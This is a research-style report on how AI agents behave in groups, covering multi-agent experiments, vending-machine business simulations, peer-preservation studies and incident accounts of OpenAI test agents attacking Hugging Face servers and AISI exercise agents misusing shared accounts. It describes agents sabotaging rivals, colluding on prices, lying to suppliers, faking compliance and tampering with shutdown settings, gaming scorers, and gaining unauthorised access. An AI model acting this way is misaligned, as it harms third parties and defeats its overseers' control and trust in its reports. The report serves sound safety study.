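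Protocol designers can reply that institutions are poorly suited to governing agents. Courts take months to deal with agents that act in seconds, laws differ between jurisdictions, and courts cannot fine owners they cannot find. Ruan makes the last point about agents that work under pseudonyms or exist for a single task, and argues that only a public blockchain can give agents that do not know one another a record that none of them controls.

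A program can impose a fine or trip a circuit breaker immediately and leave the appeal to people, so the objection about speed is weaker than it looks. The appeals still have to be affordable. At ten minutes each, the 500 cases a day in the earlier example of 5,000 agents would occupy about ten full-time reviewers, which a large marketplace could afford, but a million agents would require about 2,000 reviewers.

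Borders are a more serious problem. Companies could try to avoid this problem by signing contracts with one another, but Ruan points out that the number of contracts grows with the square of the number of companies. Covering every pair takes 45 contracts for ten companies and 499,500 for 1,000. Ruan takes this as a reason for shared rules on a blockchain, but it is an equally good reason for public law, which covers strangers without a contract. Tomašev and colleagues want countries to harmonise their rules so that misaligned agents have no safe haven.

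Ruan accepts that a single company can govern its agents with an ordinary database, that a group of known companies may not need a blockchain either, and that the case for one rests on pseudonymous agents. This is hard to reconcile with Ruan's design, which treats agents as legally identifiable businesses, and with *AgentCity*, which ties every agent to a responsible human. Ordinary courts can reach many of the owners a market can identify. When owners can't be identified, these designs have nobody to hold to account, and the market has to rely on deposits and technical limits.

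Institutions also concentrate power. Tomašev and colleagues warn that powerful people, or the agents themselves, could capture the identity register or the circuit breakers and disable them or use them against others. If the convergence thesis is right, the regulator is one of the first things an ambitious agent would want to control, because deciding who may trade would help with almost any goal.

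*AgentCity* assumes that at least one of its three branches stays honest. If most of the agents are hostile and the human judges are compromised, the agents can write harmful rules and the software will enforce them. To make bribery expensive, each judge on a panel of five would deposit a fifth of the value of the job under review, and an attacker would have to compensate four of them for losing their deposits. The researchers consider such a bribe irrational because it would cost 80% of the job's value, but an attacker able to take the whole value would still gain the remaining 20%. With the panel of seven that they recommend, the bribe would be cheaper, at 71%, because each judge would have less to lose.

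## What experiments with groups of agents find

Claude Opus 4.6 never took a shortcut when Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues tested it alone. But when Anthropic had three copies of the model work on the same codebase, most runs ended with one copy locking the others out or without a settlement. Tests of single agents may therefore miss some of what agents do in groups.

Such conduct can have several causes. An agent may take control because control helps with its task, as the convergence thesis predicts. It may mistake a colleague for an attacker because it does not know who the other agents are. Or it may be playing a role, such as a ruthless trader, because the test resembles a game or a story. Telling agents about one another would prevent such mistakes but would not remove the incentive to take control. Role-playing in a test may not carry over to real work.

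### Three copies, three languages

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes the codebase experiment, modeled on something the company had seen in real use. Anthropic gave three copies of one Claude model a virtual machine each and told them to rewrite the same Python program, which ran on a fourth machine. Each copy had to use a different language, such as Rust, TypeScript or Go. At first, the copies had no information about one another. Anthropic ran 120 four-hour episodes with each model.

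All the models soon assumed somebody was obstructing them on purpose. They disabled one another's accounts, ran scripts that kept finding and killing rival programs, and planted malicious code disguised as another agent's. One Opus 4.6 agent planned to make its Rust program identify itself as TypeScript so that the TypeScript agent's watchdog would not kill it.

The models differed most in how their conflicts ended. Anthropic counts a run as a truce when all three agents agree to a resolution, and 98% of the Mythos 5 runs ended that way. In many successful runs, the agents worked out that the others had conflicting instructions, apologised in notes left in the code, removed their malicious programs and asked a human to step in. Most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or were never settled.

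The 98% figure describes only how the conflicts ended. Mythos-class models often locked the others out and only later restored their access. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues counted every use of a shortcut, and by that standard, many runs that ended in a truce would still include misconduct.

Ignorance explains much of how the fighting began, since nobody had told the agents about one another and many stopped once they understood the situation. It isn't the full explanation, because one Mythos Preview agent considered revoking the others' access while noting that this might harm "real colleagues". The agents also had a conflict of interest. Only one language could win, so control of the machine was useful to all three, whereas the agents in Harris and Suo's grid worlds had unrelated goals. Role-playing is a less likely cause, because the task was ordinary programming and Anthropic had seen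 similar behaviour outside a test.

Anthropic suspects that success depends on whether a model considers what the other agents want and is willing to stop and defer to a person when instructions conflict. A more capable model will not necessarily do either, and it can lock other agents out faster. Repeating the experiment with agents that know about one another from the start would show how much of the sabotage came from ignorance.

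### The tournament

In several Mythos 5 episodes, the agents held a tournament to decide which language to use. They agreed to compare the program's performance in each language and let the winner keep the codebase. The agent working in Rust looked for measures that would seem neutral to the others but favour Rust, and reminded itself to be "careful not to be seen as metric shopping". Rust won, and the other agents abandoned their users' instructions.

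The agents settled the matter without force, and the program may have ended up in a sensible language. But three users had asked for three different things, and the agents decided among themselves which user would get what they wanted, which no user had authorised. Counting the tournament as a truce, alongside truces that refer the conflict to a person, hides the fact that the agents made this decision themselves.

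The tournament also complicates Bostrom's suggestion that agents may have reason to keep their word so that others will deal with them. The losing agents kept their word to the winner, against their own users' interests. The Rust agent gained influence by helping to choose the rules, and a safeguard that checks only for seized accounts would miss this.

### Copies in a queue

Anthropic also asked agents to get jobs accepted by a system with limited capacity. The agents had no other way to coordinate, so they set up background programs that requested a slot 30 times a second. In one run, they made 2.4 million requests and the system accepted 117.

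This resembles the laboratory whose agents reserved half of the cluster and left it idle, and a calculation shows why an agent would lose by stopping first. Suppose ten agents share a queue that picks requests at random. If each sends one request a second, each gets 10% of the slots. If one agent sends 30 a second while the others still send one, it gets 77%. Once they all send 30, each is back to 10%, but an agent that returned to one request a second would get only 0.4%.

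The agents were clearly seeking a resource for their tasks, so this is the competition the convergence thesis predicts. But the 2.4 million requests come from a single run, and they did not benefit the group. The run is better evidence that agents can ruin a shared resource than that one agent can gain power over the others.

The agents' similarity probably made the rush worse. Anthropic found that agents with the same model and similar instructions often make the same choice even when they have many options. When 30 agents began building a game at the same time, 18 gave their code branch the same name. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, where each player gains by betraying the other but both do better by cooperating, the agents settled on one strategy and all defected at the same moment. Anthropic expects agents from different companies to vary more. It suggests a shared forum where agents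 can agree on rules, though this would work only if they are inclined to cooperate.

Another Anthropic experiment measured how poorly a single agent's results can predict a group's, though the agents in it were not seeking power. Groups of four agents had to choose between two options, such as two candidates for a job. All four knew the facts that favored the wrong option, while the facts that favored the right one were divided among them. A single agent that had all the facts was right almost every time. Most models' groups were right in 17 to 36% of 400 episodes, and Mythos 5 groups in about 85%.

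Groups can also do more than separate agents. Anthropic had 45 Mythos Preview agents search 15 software projects for security flaws and gave them a forum for sharing their work. The group found 266 flaws, while agents working separately found 21 with about a quarter of the computation. But roughly half of the flaws the group found were outside the parts of the code that the separate agents had been told to search. Within those parts, both methods found about the same number of flaws per unit of computation. The group's advantage therefore came largely from its freedom to choose where to look.

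### Prices that match to the penny

In a Bertrand pricing game, sellers of the same product choose their prices and buyers go to the cheapest. If the sellers all have the same costs, competition should push the price down to cost. Anthropic put three to eight agents in such a game, gave each a wholesale price of 10, and had each maximise its own profit. When the agents had a private channel, they began to collude almost immediately and had agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Without a direct channel, they still matched one another's prices to the penny by watching a public board of listings.

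Profit alone can explain this. Suppose three sellers with a unit cost of 10 charge 15 and share 90 buyers, so that each earns 150 a round. A seller that charges a cent less gets all 90 buyers and earns 449 that round. If the others then cut their prices to cost permanently, it earns nothing more, so undercutting is worth about three rounds of sharing. With eight sellers, it is worth about eight rounds. In a game that lasts much longer than that, sellers who expect retaliation earn more by keeping the price up.

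The version with the private channel is the stronger evidence, because the agents wrote down what they were doing. Matching prices could also result from honest competition, if all the sellers cut their prices to cost. How far the price stays above 10 would distinguish collusion from competition, but Anthropic gives no figure for the version without a channel.

The private agreements did not result from the agents' ignorance of one another, and the agents didn't need to be imitating anyone to make them. But whether the result counts as power-seeking is debatable. Together the sellers gained market power that none could have gained alone, yet an owner who asked only for profit might be pleased. The buyers lose, as they did in the *Institutional AI* experiment.

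### Vending machines and the threat of shutdown

Vending-Bench, a test by the company Andon Labs, puts a model in charge of a vending machine business for a simulated year. In the Arena version, several models run rival machines at the same location and can email, pay and trade with one another. *Andon Labs*, a web page about the company's role in testing Claude models, quotes the prompt given to Mythos Preview, which included a warning that the least profitable agents would be shut down.

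Opus 4.6 organised a cartel. According to Inc., its rivals were GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and the older Opus 4.5, and it tried to recruit one of them by mentioning that GPT-5.2's agent was already coordinating prices with Opus 4.6. Futurism reported that Opus 4.6 also steered competitors towards expensive suppliers.

Anthropic found that training Opus 4.7 in business skills and in resisting hostile agents had contributed to dishonesty. Its *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.8 explains that the company removed this training from the newer model. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that earlier models had lied about paying refunds and used their control of supplies to dictate a competitor's prices, but that it found no such cases with Opus 4.8.

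Price-fixing became less common but did not disappear. In one run, Opus 4.8 noticed that it had a tool for reporting unfair behaviour, reasoned that no rule prohibited coordination, and raised the prices of its main drinks by about 34%. It often threatened a price war against agents that undercut the agreed price. When it declined to collude, it seemed to do so mainly to avoid punishment, whereas the older Sonnet 4.5 had talked about ethics.

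Opus 4.8 was also much easier to cheat. It sent fraudulent wholesalers about 30 times as much money as Opus 4.7 did, and accepted supplier prices about twice as high. The comparison is good evidence that competitive training was part of the problem, though the two models may differ in other ways. Removing the training may not last, because owners whose agents deal with strangers in an open ecosystem would soon want agents that can recognise a scam. Anthropic is working on training that teaches business skills without the dishonesty.

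Claude Fable 5, the next model, partly reversed the improvement. *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (Andon Labs, 2026) reports that it was the only model to propose price-fixing in five Arena runs against Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. Opus 4.8 accepted such proposals, and GPT-5.5 never did. In other business simulations, Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12. If the two models were equally inclined to collude, a gap at least this large would still appear by chance about 10% of the time. Fable 5 also sent roughly six times as many emails to other agents, which explains only part of the difference.

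The clearest case of power-seeking in these runs is Fable 5's plan to make a competitor depend on it for wholesale goods so that it could dictate prices. The agents had instructions to make money, so seeking money is not evidence of instrumental goals. But nobody had told Fable 5 to control a rival's supplies, which it planned to do as a way to make more money. Fable 5 still finished behind both of the other models.

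A serious alternative explanation is that the models were playing a part and would behave differently outside a game. They often recognised the simulation, and Fable 5 considered withholding refunds because the customers weren't real. But Fable 5 described price-fixing as "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation" before proposing it later in the same run, and it refused to commit insurance fraud even when Andon Labs pushed it to. A model that considered everything a harmless game would have had no reason to refuse. Andon Labs speculates that the model may avoid what is easy to detect rather than what is most harmful.

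### Good marks in the audit, broken promises in the Arena

Anthropic's own alignment tests gave a different ranking. The *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two versions of the same underlying model, rates Mythos 5 as roughly comparable to Opus 4.8 in alignment. The contrast is sharper for Claude Opus 5. Its *System Card* (July 2026) calls it Anthropic's most aligned model so far on the company's automated behavioural audit. In an Arena round the same month, Opus 5 broke 11 agreements, while OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol broke two and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 broke one, according to TechFeed. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) reports that Opus 5 also invented supplier bids.

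Both results can be accurate, because the audit covers a wide range of situations and the Arena covers one that rewards ruthlessness. Breaking promises wasn't necessary to win the Arena, where GPT-5.6 Sol finished first with about $7,400 and Opus 5 second with about $7,000.

It is harder to tell how much the presence of rivals contributed. Cartels need partners, so they cannot form in a test with one agent. Agents also lie to suppliers in the single-agent version, where the instruction to make money is enough to produce the lies. Retail Systems' *AI Model Cheats Its Way to Top Score in Vending Machine Simulation* reports that misbehaviour is more pronounced in the Arena. But the Arena adds both competition and messaging between rivals, so the comparison cannot show which matters more.

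### Protecting another model from shutdown

An agent may also break its instructions for another agent's benefit. *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* (Potter, Crispino and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models, including GPT 5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek V3.1, in scenarios where following instructions would lead to another model's shutdown. *I'm Sorry Hal, I Can't Say That* (Toback, 2026) describes one of these scenarios, in which a fictional company called OpenBrain told Gemini 3 Pro to decommission a server.

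The prompts did not ask the models to protect anyone. They only described the model's past dealings with the other model, or peer. All eight nevertheless protected the peer in some runs, and the researchers found four methods:

- putting deliberate errors into their answers;
- changing system settings to disable the shutdown;
- pretending to comply when they expected monitoring;
- copying the peer's weights, the numbers that make up a model, to another location.

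AI Productivity's *Berkeley Study* reports that Gemini 3 Flash tampered with the shutdown settings 99.7% of the time, which was the highest rate and not a typical one. Models protected cooperative peers more often, but they also protected peers they recognised as uncooperative.

The usual argument about instrumental goals doesn't explain the result, because protecting the peer did not help with the task and often defeated it. Nor does ignorance, because the models knew about the peer and what the order would do. Imitation is more plausible. According to Fortune (2026), the researchers suggest that the models may have learned from human writing to protect others, or may have a general aversion to harming other agents. Comparing orders to delete a peer with orders to delete something equally valuable, such as years of research data, could help distinguish loyalty to other models from a reluctance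 to destroy things.

The models in the study also protected themselves more strongly when a peer was present. If that holds in real use, tests that leave out other agents underestimate how often a model will resist shutdown. However, the peer in these scenarios was mostly a description, so the study doesn't show two agents working together to stay in operation, only how one model behaves when it is told about another.

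### Crimes in a simulated world

In Emergence World, a company's simulation of agents living together, ten agents running on Gemini 3 Flash committed 683 recorded "crimes" in 15 days, while the Claude agents committed none. That is an average of about 4.6 crimes per Gemini agent per day, but one agent could have committed a large share of them. The agents also reacted to one another, so the crimes were not independent decisions. The people who design such a simulation decide what counts as a crime.

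The differences between models are more informative than the total. The Claude agents did not steal or attack, so living together is not enough on its own to make agents do so. Gemini 3 Flash also broke rules when it worked alone in the experiments by Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues, so its record in a group was not entirely surprising. Opus 4.6 is more worrying because its clean record in those experiments did not predict the sabotage and cartels.

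Simulations often give agents a reason to fear for their existence, as the Arena's prompt did. An agent that seeks money because it was told the poorest will be shut down is following an incentive that the designers wrote. Its behaviour can show which methods it chooses, whether it respects the rules under pressure and how it compares with other models, but it cannot show that the agent would have tried to survive without the threat, as the convergence thesis claims it would.

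The threat may not be the cause of the misconduct. Azarm and colleagues threatened system-administration agents with termination and found no increase in power-seeking. To test this in a simulation, the designers would have to run the same world with and without the threat. If agents kept hoarding after the threat was removed, and money was not their assigned goal, that would be much better evidence of an instrumental goal.

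## What the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face did

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a test broke into real servers belonging to Hugging Face, which had no part in the test. OpenAI had meant each agent to work alone, but about 1,200 of them found one another and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined the attack.

The most detailed study of the agents' conduct is *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by Wijk and Cotra of METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. The three spent six days at OpenAI. OpenAI published its own account on the day the study came out, in a technical report and a shorter summary, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The investigators and OpenAI agree on most of the events but disagree about the agents' goals.

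### A test that many agents could not pass honestly

On 7 July, OpenAI began giving tens of thousands of agents tasks from ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability. Each agent had to break into a program through one specified weakness and bring back a hidden piece of data, called a flag, as proof. The instructions warned that any other approach would fail.

Many of the tasks were impossible because the specified weakness did not allow a break-in. Wijk and colleagues cite the test creators' estimate that this is true of 30 to 40% of the programs. OpenAI found that 198 of the 898 tasks, or 22%, had never been solved by any model. These made up 93% of the tasks that came up on the agents' message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one.

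In the experiment by Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues, a blocked official route led agents to break rules. An impossible task is an extreme case of a blocked route. An agent could have stopped and reported that its task was broken, but OpenAI found that its agents rarely gave up. The longer they could work, the more likely they were to end up on the message board. OpenAI is now expanding training that rewards models for recognising a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping safely.

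### From a note to an attack

The agents' message board was on an OpenAI server from which they could install software. Agents had first left notes for one another there during training, two months before the attack.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent in training leaves a note asking others for a missing file |
| 26 May | Agents gain internet access that OpenAI had not allowed |
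| 26 June | Agents gain administrator access to the server |
| 4 to 6 July | Heavy use by agents brings the server down, and OpenAI rebuilds it, which erases the messages |
| 8 July | With the tests running again, agents set up a new message board |
| 10 July | An agent finds Hugging Face users' credentials exposed on the internet and shares them |
| 11 July | Agents run their own commands on Hugging Face's servers, and hundreds join the attack |
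| 12 July | Many agents, including the attack's main coordinators, stop at the same moment for unknown reasons, while others extend their access |
| 13 July | Hugging Face shuts the agents out |
| 19 to 20 July | An alert leads OpenAI to the agents' activity and then to the link with Hugging Face |

OpenAI had earlier chances to intervene. One of its teams saw an agent using the message board in late May. On 27 June, staff responding to an alert traced suspicious activity to an ExploitGym run and advised that the run did not need to stop. According to OpenAI, the leaders who handled the July outage did not know that the board existed or why it mattered. OpenAI (2026) made the incident public on 21 July.

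By then, agents had run code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, gained the equivalent of administrator access to one group of machines, and downloaded four private code repositories and a limited amount of other private data. OpenAI reports that its own customers' data was not affected.

Most of the agents taking the test had no part in this. If OpenAI launched at least 20,000, the 1,200 on the board were at most 6% of them. But of 533 agents active on the board around the start of the attack, over 90% quickly joined in. An average over all the agents would therefore have poorly predicted what an agent did once it had found the others. The 90% figure isn't typical of agents in general either, because those that found the board were mostly stuck and already looking for a way to cheat.

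### A founder and its successor

The agent that started the main board called itself PHASEONE10841, after its task. After concluding that the task was impossible, it posted a request for ideas late on 8 July. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages.

About ten hours after the board began, a new agent arrived with the same task and a much higher compute limit. It asked for the founder's notes. The founder reasoned that the newcomer could take over the research, and sent it a file of findings and unfinished projects, which allowed the work to continue after the founder's run ended.

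The successor set hundreds of agents to work on ways to make a cheated result look honest. It issued about 10% of all assignments on the board while it was active, but its share fell from about 20% on 9 July to about 5% by 11 July as other coordinators became busier. Agents that accepted its assignments often passed parts of them on to other agents. Wijk and colleagues chose 30 agents at random and found that nine had received work that traced back to the successor. Because the sample was small, the true share could be anywhere from about 17% to 48%.

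The successor was influential, but it did not command the group or lead the attack. The founder had prompted the search for Hugging Face credentials, a different agent found them, and others coordinated the break-in. The successor assigned agents to look for a connection between Hugging Face's systems and the programs in the test. It seems to have lost interest when they found none, although its record ends soon afterwards.

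The agents also developed rules for working together. They claimed ownership of shared files, asked one another to hold off, vetoed plans and eventually signed some messages to prevent impersonation. The rules did not always work. When the owner of one shared file did not respond, a teammate announced a countdown, waited for objections and then replaced the file. The owner later thanked the teammate. Another agent allowed about 40 seconds for a veto before going ahead with a riskier plan. One group complained that others had ignored its requests to pause.

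### Agents that risked their own tasks

Some of the group's experiments could crash the run of the agent that tried them or make that agent fail its task. The successor assigned several long-running agents to recruit volunteers, and these recruiters looked for agents with little budget left. One volunteer got permission to proceed only if it accepted "permadeath". In an earlier experiment, a volunteer never reported back, and the other agents warned everyone not to repeat the test.

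The recruiters often argued that a volunteer had nothing to lose. Many agents had already seen their flag by a forbidden route and believed this would disqualify them. One agent with a very large remaining budget hesitated to end its run, but agreed after deciding that it probably had almost no chance of success anyway.

Wijk and colleagues describe many agents as motivated to help their peers, and they noticed no agents that took help while avoiding shared work. But an agent that expects to fail regardless loses little by making a sacrifice. The agents were also still interested in passing their own tasks. The agent that first proposed one type of experiment cancelled its own attempt minutes before finishing because it judged the risk to its task too high for the likely benefit.

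Agents volunteered to end their runs, even though staying in operation comes first on Bostrom's list of instrumental goals. This may not count against the convergence thesis, because most volunteers had little running time left to protect, and their results helped other instances of the same model pursue the same kind of goal. Their behavior is consistent with Bostrom's point about copies that share a goal, but agents that had simply learned to cooperate would do the same.

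### What the agents wanted from Hugging Face

The agents could have cheated without breaking into Hugging Face. Within hours of starting the board, they had found a general way to work out the flags without completing the tasks. But they had also read the ExploitGym paper and concluded that the scorer would check how each agent had obtained its flag. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so an agent could have submitted its flag and received full marks.

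OpenAI's technical report presents the attack as a search for solutions, because agents had inferred that Hugging Face might host answers to their tasks. Wijk and colleagues conclude that learning how the scorer worked was a more important motive, because many agents were already confident that their tasks had no honest solution. OpenAI's summary partly supports them, explaining that beliefs about the scorer often kept agents working on the attack for days after they had found the correct flag.

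The most direct evidence is an analysis of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour of recruitment. It is based on their chains of thought, the text that a reasoning model writes before it acts. Most agents gave several reasons:

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of other agents' attempts | 89 |
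| Shared infrastructure or credentials more broadly | 66 |
| Exploring in case something useful turned up | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent, or a division of labour | 25 |
| Resetting the program they had to break into | 25 |
| Helping peers or the group | 21 |

Around 60% of the agents were motivated mainly by the scorer, and roughly 30% by solutions or other agents' records. These motives were often hard to tell apart, since an agent might want another's records to see how the scorer had handled them. The dispute over the agents' motives is therefore mostly about which ones to emphasize.

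An agent that only wants an answer can stop when it has one, but an agent that is unsure whether its answer will be accepted might go on longer, because it can always look for more information about the judge. Bostrom's paperclip maker keeps checking its count out of similar uncertainty.

The exact percentages are uncertain because an AI model produced them. Wijk and colleagues had about 1,300 records of agents' runs, many of them millions of words or word fragments long, and 1.2 million message board entries. They used GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse most of this material and did not have time to check the table's classifications in detail. They found that the model made errors and often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about. The model had also taken part in the incident, and they could not rule out that it misled them.

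The basic facts are more certain. The investigators matched 99 of 100 randomly chosen messages to agents in their records, so they are unlikely to have missed a large part of the group. Some agents tampered with the records of their own actions, but the cases the investigators found were small tests aimed at the automated scorer rather than people.

### Whether this was power-seeking

The agents gained credentials, administrator access and the use of outside computers without authorisation from OpenAI or the owners, which clearly counts as power-seeking. Many agents wrote that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task, and Wijk and colleagues saw no case in which an agent concluded that it was an intended part of the test, so ambiguous instructions do not explain the attack.

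It is less clear that the agents wanted power for anything beyond the test. The group's main projects were all attempts to pass it. When Hugging Face cut off their access, some agents assumed the service was overloaded and waited for it to recover. An agent determined to keep its access would probably have responded more forcefully.

Some agents gathered access without knowing how they would use it. OpenAI found that some stopped reasoning about their own tasks and began to pursue credentials, information and other capabilities that might help the group. One wrote that it had "diverged into swarm/auxiliary" work. The agent that first ran commands on Hugging Face's servers had no clear plan either. It reasoned that even if the records there contained no solution, they might contain something new that could help others.

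The convergence thesis predicts this for an agent that doesn't know what it will need, so the incident is good evidence that agents can pursue access as an instrumental goal on real systems. It gives little support to the stronger claim that they will pursue access without limit. The group's aims probably had not drifted in Anderson's sense, because the access still served the test.

Between 13 and 19 July, agents gained administrator control of a research cluster in OpenAI's own systems. On 19 July, agents running on a different unreleased model used material that earlier agents had left behind to regain administrator access to the software server, so stopping the original agents would not have prevented this. Wijk and colleagues did not examine these later events, so the only account of them is OpenAI's.

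### Access, training and deference

Agents began seeking access before they had peers to influence them. On 8 May, an agent in training had to complete a spreadsheet but could not reach the files it needed. It tried to get onto the internet through the software server, failed, and accidentally left a file on the server. The agent that founded the July board was also looking for a way to cheat before it thought of asking other agents for help. Both agents may have sought access as a means to complete their tasks, since each was blocked and access would have helped.

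OpenAI's training may explain why the agents behaved this way so readily. OpenAI had trained the research model behind most of the attack to persist and to collaborate with other agents. It believes the habit of collaborating spread from an official tool to unofficial channels. During one training run that contributed to the model, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly constant, but serious cases, such as sharing data with other agents, rose sharply.

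Training also rewarded some cheating. In one task, an agent that had to recreate a program gained access to the hidden original, copied it and received a high reward. Agents also tried to probe the system outside the task more often as training went on. The more reassuring trend that Alparslan and colleagues found may not hold for agents like these, which could earn rewards by using tools to gain access.

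The research model had trained while the earlier message board was in use, so its agents may have been repeating something they had learned when they built another in July. This makes the incident weaker evidence that agents will organise themselves without such training. The agents may still have been reasoning instrumentally, because a model may learn through training that access is useful.

Deference to peers best explains how quickly the attack grew. The share of agents on the board that took part rose from about 20% to over 90% after one agent showed that it could read data from Hugging Face's servers. Another agent had paused because running code there would be unauthorised, but it continued when a peer posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, as if the peer could authorise it. A third acknowledged that the attack was out of scope, then reasoned: "task impossible, peers doing it. We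 should continue."

Only 25 of the 100 agents in the analysis mentioned an assignment or a division of labour, and 21 mentioned helping others. These numbers may understate peer influence, since an agent can follow others without giving that as a reason. But they suggest that most agents also expected something useful from the attack.

Agents sometimes restrained one another. One considered emailing a dataset's owner to ask for access and proposed this on the message board. Another vetoed it as social engineering (manipulating people to get into a system), and the first agent dropped the plan. A few agents left the group because they thought its activities were unethical. But Wijk and colleagues found only three to six cases in which an agent considered alerting a human, and none in which an agent tried to. Some agents raised their concerns on the message board instead, treating the group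 as the authority.

These explanations are compatible. An impossible task gave agents a reason to seek access, training made it natural to treat strangers as colleagues, and those strangers' messages turned separate attempts at cheating into a joint attack. The incident can't show how much each contributed, because nearly all the agents had the same training, similar tasks and access to the same board. The agents exchanged discoveries and divided the work, so this was more than a correlated failure, but their similarity probably made it easier for them to agree on a goal. It also meant they shared a mistaken belief about the scorer.

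### An unreleased model without its usual safeguards

About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on the research model, which OpenAI never intended to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available. Sol agents played a smaller part, but one repeated a break-in at Hugging Face and another copied private data into a public dataset, so the behaviour was not confined to the research model.

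Both models lacked safeguards found in the agents that OpenAI's customers use. OpenAI had switched off the filters that block hacking to measure the models' full abilities, and it was not monitoring their reasoning during the test. In later experiments, OpenAI found that the software and instructions it uses in its products could make a model more than 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym tasks. It also found that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face's systems. But OpenAI had already used lessons from the incident to improve its monitors, so this is not a fair test of how they would have handled an unexpected incident.

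Making each agent 100 times safer may not make a group attack 100 times less likely. Suppose one agent in 1,000 would start a message board like this one. Among 20,000 agents, at least one almost certainly will. If the rate falls to one in 100,000, the chance that at least one agent starts a board is still 18%, and others may then join. Safeguards would help more if they also stopped agents from joining.

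OpenAI calls the incident an outlier caused by a rare combination of impossible tasks, long runs and messages that led agents away from their goals. These conditions are not rare individually. Agents in ordinary use are also given tasks they cannot complete, and agents in open ecosystems are supposed to exchange messages with parties they don't know.

### Separate runs that shared accounts

A smaller incident at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) later the same month mostly involved another company's model. AISI's *Incident Report* describes a hacking exercise that the institute ran 122 times with seven models. In ten of these runs, agents took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 accounted for 17 and GPT-5.6 Sol for two. One agent left public messages on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, offering to work with other agents on the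 same challenge. It also left accounts and instructions for using them, which agents in later runs found and used. In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and invented several people to press a maintainer into accepting it, but the maintainer refused. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the models' hacking filters. Some runs also had faulty instructions that made the task seem impossible by permitted means. The faulty instructions cannot fully explain this behaviour, because agents also broke the rules in some runs where they had everything they needed. In its August account, AISI could not yet say how far the agent had believed that its targets were part of a fictional exercise. The incident still suggests that agents can find unofficial ways to work together without the training that OpenAI gave its research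 model.

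## Whether protocol safeguards would stop such behaviour

In the AISI exercise, agents logged in to GitHub with accounts that other agents had created, as Anderson also notes. The logins were valid, but GitHub could not tell from them which agent was acting or who had allowed it to. Identity registries, signed permissions and ratings could in principle supply that information, but the best-studied open registry consists mostly of inactive entries and doubtful reviews. The OpenAI agents built a working identity check of their own, but used it to coordinate a project that nobody had authorised.

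### Half a million registrations, few working agents

Xiong and colleagues collected every registration and rating under ERC-8004 on three blockchains, from the launch on 29 January 2026 to 13 May. They found 173,473 registered agents. To separate working agents from reserved names, they checked whether each entry pointed to a valid description file that listed at least one service.

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
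|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with a valid file and a listed service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Ratings | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Ratings with no evidence of a payment or task | 98.7% | 100.0% | 99.3% |
| Reviewers flagged as probable false identities | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents with no ratings left once flagged reviewers are removed | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
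| Median cost of posting a rating | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |

About 12,000 agents, or 7% of the total, pass the test for a working agent. Even that may be an overcount, because a listed service may have no customers. More than half of Ethereum's entries point to no file. Many of the others are near-copies, since the 50 most common descriptions cover 77% of the agents with a usable description.

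*From Agent Identity to Agent Economy* (Mafrur and Khusumanegara, 2026) found even less activity among the first 10,000 agents on Ethereum. By 9 April 2026, only 67 listed a service and 628 had received feedback. Only 19 had a description, a service, feedback and a registration on another blockchain. But Ethereum had more than 13,000 registrations on launch day, so this sample may consist entirely of names that people rushed to claim that day.

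Ownership was also concentrated, with ten wallets holding 51% of the 10,000 agents. Such concentration is not always a sign of fraud. Xiong and colleagues found that the platform Nookplot received 6,975 identities on Base and passed nearly all of them to separate addresses.

The registry has grown quickly since. *Web3 x AI Agents* (2025), a survey with figures updated to 1 September 2026, counts 455,748 registrations on the same three blockchains and 530,266 across 16. In *The Web4 Agent Economy*, Jin, Wu and colleagues (2026) counted only 386,665 across 26 networks on 3 August. Their figures for Ethereum and Base are lower than those Xiong and colleagues found in May, so the public index Jin and Wu's team used probably omits some entries.

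Payment systems show more evidence of use. Jin and colleagues found 11.64 million x402 payments on Base in 30 days, totalling $639,049, or about five cents each, so spending limits on this system currently protect small sums. They also sorted 377 problems that developers of this kind of payment software had reported. Missing security controls were the most common kind, and only about half of the 377 problems had received a substantive response.

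### Reviews for a quarter of a cent

Only about 900 of the 155,300 ratings in the study by Xiong and colleagues linked to a payment or a task. Reviewers might have been real customers who left out the link, so the researchers also checked for payments. On Base, just 6.2% of reviewers had sent any payment of the type that x402 normally uses.

They looked for Sybil attacks by tracing each reviewer's wallet back to the wallet that first funded it and flagging reviewers with a common source. Shared funding suggests a Sybil attack but doesn't prove one, because customers of the same exchange may also receive their first coins from one wallet. The reviewers' behaviour strengthens the case, since linked groups worked through long lists of agents, reusing the same scores and labels, and one reviewer on Base rated the same agent 1,181 times.

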